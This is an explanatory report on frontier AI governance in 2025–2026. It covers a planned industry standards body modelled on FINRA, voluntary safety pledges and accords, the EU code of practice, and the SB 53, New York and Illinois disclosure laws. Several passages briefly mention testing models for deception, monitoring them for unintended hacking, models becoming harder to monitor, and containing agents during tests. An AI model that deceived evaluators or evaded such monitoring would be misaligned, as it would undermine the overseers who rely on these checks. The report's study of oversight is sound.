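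Developers can also take a slower, more formal route. In June 2026 the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) invited companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to help write a framework for managing frontier AI risks (*Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). An accredited committee runs the project, and the Forum's director supports it. The committee will have to deal with the uncertainty that Roberts and Ziosi (2025) raised in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* about what to standardise for advanced AI, when, and who should do it.

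### A plan for a Standards Authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a new American body much stronger than the Forum. Industry would provide most of its funding, the federal government would oversee it, and its board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. As Hassabis explained in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the body would choose benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, then test those models for dangerous abilities and signs of deception. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

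Rivals were unusually complimentary about the framework; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Hassabis said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. The White House was considering a similar plan, but it stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration for a draft executive order. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (in Chinese), adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had opposed it publicly.

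The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find agreement within the industry first, so they continued without the government. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, with no government oversight. OpenAI's statement is good evidence that the project exists, but the details come from unnamed people. No launch had been reported by early December 2026, so it is safest to treat SAFA as a plan.

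Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists the proposed work. SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, and set the qualifications for independent auditors. It would also define how developers' voluntary commitments should work in practice. That last task could be the most useful, because outsiders can't check the vaguer promises in safety frameworks until someone specifies what they require.

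In September, the working group was still debating whether SAFA should test models itself, because some members thought the government's own testing centre, CAISI, lacked the resources. The group had considered well-known people for the top jobs but hadn't approached all of them, and it hadn't decided who could join. According to 李, the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, although SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

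### How FINRA works

Hassabis modeled his proposal on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private non-profit that regulates American brokerage firms. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) notes that its members' fees fund it. FINRA is easiest to understand by following a new firm that wants to buy and sell shares for the public.

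Federal law generally requires the firm to join FINRA before opening for business. The firm then has to follow FINRA's rules, including those on how brokers may advertise and what they may recommend to a customer. FINRA drafts these rules, but it must submit them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, which invites public comments and has to approve the important ones. FINRA's examiners inspect the firm from time to time. They can demand records and testimony, and refusing to cooperate is itself an offence.

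If the examiners find a breach, FINRA can fine the firm, suspend it or expel it. Expulsion usually puts a firm out of business, because only members can legally deal with the public. The firm can appeal, first inside FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can change its rules.

| | FINRA | Frontier Model Forum | SAFA, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokerage firms | By choice, for companies that meet the criteria | Undecided |
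| Rules | Binding | Recommendations | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors |
| Examinations | Can demand records and testimony | None described | Help for outside testers; its own tests under debate |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | None described | Not set out |
| Government supervisor | The SEC | None | None at launch |

A purely voluntary body could have some of the same powers as one that firms must join by law. Its members could sign a contract that lets inspectors in and obliges them to pay fines. But these powers are much weaker when membership is voluntary, because a company that dislikes a penalty can leave.

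Suppose membership is worth v to a company, in reputation and sales. The company will never pay a fine f that is larger than v, since leaving would be cheaper. If the body catches a breach with probability q, the expected fine is qf, which can't be more than qv. So the body can deter a breach only if the company would gain less than

q × v

from committing it. With invented figures, if membership is worth $100 million and the body catches one breach in four, it can't deter anything that would gain the company more than $25 million. Leaving a test setting out of a report gains a developer much less than that. Releasing a flagship model a month early could easily gain it more. For a brokerage firm, v is close to the value of the whole business.

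FINRA's record shows that strong powers aren't enough. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said some large brokerages find an occasional fine of several million dollars cheaper than following the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted" but labeled none in the first year. A consultancy that advises securities litigators thought at least 13 deserved the label. The consultancy's clients may profit from such criticism, but FINRA's decision to label no firms is still hard to defend.

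### The case for letting developers start

Developers employ many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy want tight limits on the industry's influence, but they accept in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that this expertise has moved into private companies. Hassabis argues that a standards body would need substantial industry money to hire such people and pay for computing power.

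An industry body might also be quicker and steadier than a government one. Hassabis suggests updating the tests every quarter to begin with. CAISI, meanwhile, lost its director in July 2026 after about three months, and the administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. A private body could simply have hired him. (Whether it should hire so many people from the companies it assesses is another matter.)

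Supporters also see voluntary standards as a way to try out rules before making them law. A test that turns out to be useless does less damage while it is optional. SAFA could also supply the "industry-consensus best practices" that California's law mentions but doesn't define, though that would give three companies considerable influence over what the law means in practice. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, said in Kahn's newsletter that he understands the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but wants a clear and precise plan for making the rules mandatory, along with independent audits.

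### Rivals, antitrust and money

Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Industries have abused safety standards before. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's annual meeting with 230 recruits to stop it from approving plastic conduit, and won by 394 votes to 390. An AI standard could shut out rivals less openly, for example by requiring every developer to monitor its users, which no open-weight developer could do.

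Hassabis replies that his framework would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, and give open-source developers seats on the board. SAFA's reported plan is less reassuring because it leaves open-model developers out of the first round. This spares them some expense, but it could also mean that they have no say in rules that later apply to them. It also leaves a safety gap, since dangerous abilities aren't confined to three companies. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn describes as almost equal to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

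The lack of a government supervisor makes the antitrust problem worse. In 1975 the Supreme Court allowed stock exchanges to fix brokers' commissions, which would normally be illegal, because Congress had put the SEC in charge of supervising them. SAFA couldn't make that argument if it started deciding when members could release their models. Hassabis suggested that his federally supervised body might even coordinate a slowdown, which would be especially risky for an unsupervised group of competitors to try without legal advice.

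Nguyen and colleagues also consider who should pay. They compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA requires the public members of its board to outnumber the industry's, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that public members can gradually acquire conflicts of interest too. They propose that money from outside the industry pay for writing the specifications, that developers fund shared testing tools, and that institutions with a record of serving the public interest do the evaluations.

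This is a better design than one body that does everything, and the first part needn't cost much. The Forum ran on $3 million in 2025, which a charitable foundation could cover. Testing is the expensive part, and it also requires access to models that developers control. Nguyen and colleagues recommend multi-year contracts that tie a developer's money to access, including access to models it uses only internally, so that it can't quietly withdraw either one after a bad result. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could sign such contracts without waiting for the US government.

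## Do government pledges and laws produce common practice?

Governments could provide the supervision that a private standards body lacks. Most began by asking developers for pledges instead, and enough time has passed to judge the earliest ones.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Nine more had joined by the end of July 2024. The companies promised to have internal and external testers attack their models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, encourage people to report flaws, label AI-generated content, publicly report their models' abilities and limits, research harms to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as disease.

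Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The other five must have averaged about 54%, so even they left out much of what the rubric covered.

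A company that scored zero may simply have kept its practices private. The White House had not asked for proof, so outsiders can't tell whether such a company was careful. The scores also lack a baseline from before the pledge. OpenAI, for example, had published its GPT-4 system card four months earlier and would probably have earned some points without the pledge.

### Britain's 42 practices and the Seoul deadline

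On 27 October 2023, just before an international summit on AI safety, the UK government published a much more detailed list. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* has 42 practices in nine categories and presents them as a menu for leading developers. Six companies published their own safety policies the same day, at the government's request.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, a group of 15 researchers, quickly compared the policies with the list. They gave a company two points for each practice it met, one for each it might have met and none otherwise, and at least two people checked each score. Anthropic got 82% of the 84 possible points, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. One practice is worth 2.4 percentage points, so the gap between OpenAI and the two companies just above it is not meaningful. The review scored what companies had written,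 so it could overstate or understate what they do. Anthropic lost points partly because it seems to have read a section about training data as covering only users' data.

The results for single practices are more useful than the ranking. All six companies met "Conduct research to advance AI safety", and the reviewers suspected its wording was too vague. No company invited outsiders to examine its training data or showed that it was ready to withdraw a model quickly in a worst case. Two years later, training data was still among the subjects companies disclosed least about in the Transparency Index.

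Only Anthropic had published a safety framework by then. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one by February 2025. They also promised to define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks, according to METR.

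This is probably the best result of any of the pledges. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before Seoul, so the pledge can account for at most nine of the 12, which is still a lot. The companies had promised a specific document by a specific date, and anyone could check whether it existed. The effect then stopped. METR had already counted 12 companies in March 2025, so no new company published a framework in the following nine months. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai, which had both signed in Seoul, to publish a full framework.

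The promise to stop did much worse. Four leading developers have since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, and no government penalised them for it.

### Three accords in ten weeks

Governments and a king obtained three more sets of promises in late 2026.

| | US Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Paris Call for AI safety and security | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
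| Date | 29 September | 9 November | 4 December |
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and five others | Supporters include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI |
| Governments | United States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | None |
| Easiest promise to check | Hiring an outside auditor by 31 December | Putting test results in a public repository | Letting people appeal to a human about the most serious decisions |
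| Penalty for a breach | None announced | None announced | None |

The American accord is two pages long and creates no new regulatory requirements, Infosecurity Magazine reported. It has four layers of control, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length. Each company has to monitor its models during training and deployment, especially for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports from both.

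On 3 December the companies and the White House set deadlines, according to a Reuters story in The Standard. By 31 December each company should have its internal team and auditor and have announced a process for introducing the controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on board committees is weaker, since the companies "will aim to" have them meet by that date.

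If a company names its auditor, outsiders will be able to see that it has one. But the companies write the minimum standards themselves, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the auditor's findings. A company could therefore meet both deadlines even if its controls were weak and only its board had read a critical audit.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. LaCasse found that it was unknown whether a company would face any consequences for missing a deadline. The Cato Institute has argued that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could punish a company for breaking a public commitment. That seems plausible if a company falsely claims to have hired an auditor, but it would be much harder to prove that a company's controls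 weren't "robust". Duball pointed out that Trump didn't mention the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of these models.

The Paris Call is broader. Four civil society groups signed it alongside the ten companies and six governments, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) (in Turkish). The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces the text, which starts from the premise that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone.

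ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026, in Spanish) summarises the commitments. Developers commit to telling the public about their models' abilities, limits and known risks, letting qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and building ways to shut them down. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm. The signatories commit to publishing non-sensitive test results in standard formats in a common public repository.

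That last promise could help readers of model reports more than all the others combined. Researchers already run a shared repository, Every Eval Ever, but they can't recover settings that a developer never recorded. A repository that developers fill themselves could require those settings, if the people who design its format think to include them. It will also be easy to tell whether the repository exists.

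But BetaKit reported that the signatories don't include the American or Chinese government, Google or Meta, and that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments. Leaders from Britain and Japan and the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but none of their countries was among the first signatories. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks enforcement power. What became of Mistral's promise in Seoul is a reason to share that worry, since Mistral signed this call too.

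The Dumfries House Principles are the vaguest of the three. King Charles brought AI executives together at a Scottish country house in September, and a British charity, the Ditchley Foundation, then ran confidential talks on the wording. News reports disagree about whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse describes them as signatories, but Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that they helped with the drafting and that none has formally signed. The foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), names companies whose staff contributed but lists no signatories, so it is safer to call the companies supporters.

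Nobody could check compliance with a principle such as "Prudence at the frontier is common sense". Some of the text beneath the ten headlines is more concrete. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) mentions a right of appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions in health, justice, education and security. Hospitals and courts would have to provide most of those appeals, but they weren't at the palace.

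Anthropic and OpenAI are the only developers behind all three texts. Still, the American and Paris accords share one important principle, that someone outside the company should check its work. The 2022 joint statement by Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs included no such check. Leading developers now say publicly that they owe people an outside assessment, which makes refusing one more awkward.

### Who sees what under the EU code

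The European Union attached a voluntary code to a binding law. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to document them. Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) with comments from about 1,000 participants. The code offers one way to comply, and a developer that doesn't sign it has to satisfy the regulator another way. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

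The code's transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form, which is similar to the 2019 model card but longer and more precise. A developer fills in the model's release date, architecture, inputs and outputs, licence, intended uses, training process, data sources, computing power and energy use. The form indicates who is entitled to see each entry, and most entries are not for the public.

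| Information | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Summary of the content used for training | The public |
| Intended uses, usage policy, licence, formats, instructions for integration | Businesses that build on the model, and regulators on request |
| Computing power and energy used in training | Regulators, on request |
| Safety framework and safety report | The EU's AI Office in full, and the public in summary where this helps to manage the risk |
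| Serious incidents | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The AI Act itself requires the public summary of training content, even from developers that don't sign the code. This matters because three years of pledges had done little about training data.

The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Before selling such a model in the EU, the developer sends the AI Office a safety report. The report must justify the developer's view that the risks are acceptable, name foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and include random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from its tests.

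Reed and colleagues found neither sample questions nor concrete falsification conditions in the public reports they graded. The EU now asks developers for both. They are among the things outsiders most needed, but only the regulator is sure to get them. There are good reasons to keep some of this private, especially in biology. A regulator can also ask follow-up questions, which a reader of a system card can't. But researchers can't point out mistakes in a report they haven't seen, so the AI Office has to catch them alone.

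When the code opened for signature in the summer of 2025, Meta refused to sign, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Most other large Western developers, including IBM and Mistral, signed the whole code. IBM later scored 95 in the Transparency Index while Mistral came near the bottom, so a signature tells us little about how open a company is with the public.

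### Three state laws

California's SB 53 requires less than the EU code but makes more of it public. Besides the transparency report for each new model, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish its safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. It can redact trade secrets and dangerous details but must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

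New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. New York will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), which describes the Illinois law as similar. The laws differ mainly in how fast a developer must report an incident and who checks its work.

In California a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. In New York it will have 72 hours. A company that operates in both states will probably work to the shorter deadline everywhere, because running two procedures for one incident is a nuisance. New York could in this way set a national norm without the agreement of Congress or of any other state. (Congress could also undo it. Members have already tried to override state AI laws, as Duball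 notes.)

California's incident reports go to the state's emergency office, which must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. This is similar to NASA's reporting system for pilots, except that developers get no leniency for reporting.

Illinois is the first state to require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors, who should start about a year earlier, so the Illinois law may end up requiring what companies already do. If the first auditors are lenient, that practice could be hard to change. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set qualifications for auditors, which neither the White House accord nor the market has yet done.

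The state penalties are small. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of turnover, while the EU's maximum of 3% is $600 million. A $1 million fine is enough to make a company list its model's intended uses, but on its own it won't make anyone delay a flagship model. A lawsuit from a state's Attorney General would also bring bad publicity and could reveal internal documents.

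### Britain's route from practice to standards

Britain has no comparable law, and its AI Security Institute is trying to start from technical practice instead. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of developers' risk management practices, especially now that some dangers appear while a model is still in development. The institute plans to identify the controls developers most urgently need and to work with companies and other governments to establish best practice. It is not asking for the power to impose that best practice, but says it "could later inform formal technical standards".

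Testing before writing a standard makes sense, because a committee that starts with the standard has to guess which controls will work. The institute has tested leading models for three years and can discard controls that don't work. It also has no model of its own to sell. Once a formal standard exists, others can give it legal force. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a developer complies if it follows an official European standard, and the code of practice is partly a stopgap until there is one. Britain and Canada have agreed to work on compatible standards that each country could recognise, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

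The institute's dependence on the companies is the weak point. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, and that its access before release has been under threat. It may therefore hesitate to recommend a control that every developer dislikes. The government's other plans do little to strengthen its position. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, found in them "no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

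### Did reports change when disclosure became compulsory?

The clearest change so far is that OpenAI again covers persuasion, which it had dropped from its own safety framework. The subject now appears, as harmful manipulation, in OpenAI's separate document on the Californian and European rules. The EU code requires every signatory to its safety chapter to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. This requirement is very likely why OpenAI brought the subject back, which no pledge had led it to do.

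Anthropic also published a separate compliance framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. These second documents suggest one way companies adapt to such laws. SB 53 lets the state penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework, so every ambitious promise in that framework is a legal risk. A cautious lawyer would put only the minimum in the document the law covers and leave the ambitious promises in another. Readers would then need to know which framework the company could break without penalty under SB 53.

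Long reports are poor evidence that laws have changed practice. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, published nine months after California's law took effect, is 210 pages long, but the company was publishing very long cards before any state required one. A proper test would grade the same developers' reports from before and after January 2026 against one fixed list of criteria. The grades that Reed and colleagues gave the o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reports would be a good starting point, since all three reports came out before the EU's rules applied.

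### Minimum or ceiling?

A legal minimum can raise the average quality of reports or lower it, depending on what the best companies do. Suppose five developers have disclosure scores of 20, 30, 50, 70 and 80, an average of 50, and a law then requires at least 40. (The scores are invented.) If the two weakest rise to 40 and nobody else moves, the average becomes

(40 + 40 + 50 + 70 + 80) / 5 = 56

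If all five settle at the minimum, the average falls to 40. The law raises the two weakest by a combined 30 points, while the other three start a combined 80 points above the minimum. The law therefore lowers the average if those three lose more than 30/80, or about 38%, of that lead.

Companies have several reasons to do only what the law requires. Lawyers dislike voluntary statements that a court might later examine, and a company that meets the law can tell critics that it has done what society asked. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause because of competition, which shows how quickly developers will drop a promise that rivals don't share. It had always been free to do so, and there is no sign that SB 53, which had been in force for less than two months, influenced the decision.

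The reports don't yet show leading companies cutting their disclosures to the legal minimum. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both told the public that their newest models might be harder to monitor, and both published far more detail than California requires. They have to impress customers, investors and researchers as well as regulators. This could change if a company loses a lawsuit over something it disclosed voluntarily.

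It is less certain that the laws will improve the weakest performers' practices. California's full duties depend on revenue, so a small developer with a very capable model only has to publish basic facts about it. This spares start-ups a lot of paperwork, but a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. The open-weight models that come closest to the leading models are mostly Chinese, and an American state would struggle to penalise a foreign company over files that anyone can download. The companies most likely to improve are large American ones that have disclosed little, such as xAI and Meta, because they have plenty of revenue and can't easily leave California's market.

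A legal minimum is less likely to become the most that developers do if it can rise. SB 53 allows for this because it refers to "industry-consensus best practices", which can change. If the British institute's work produces a recognised practice for, say, containing AI agents during tests, a developer in California will have to address it, without any new legislation, in a public document that the state can hold the developer to.
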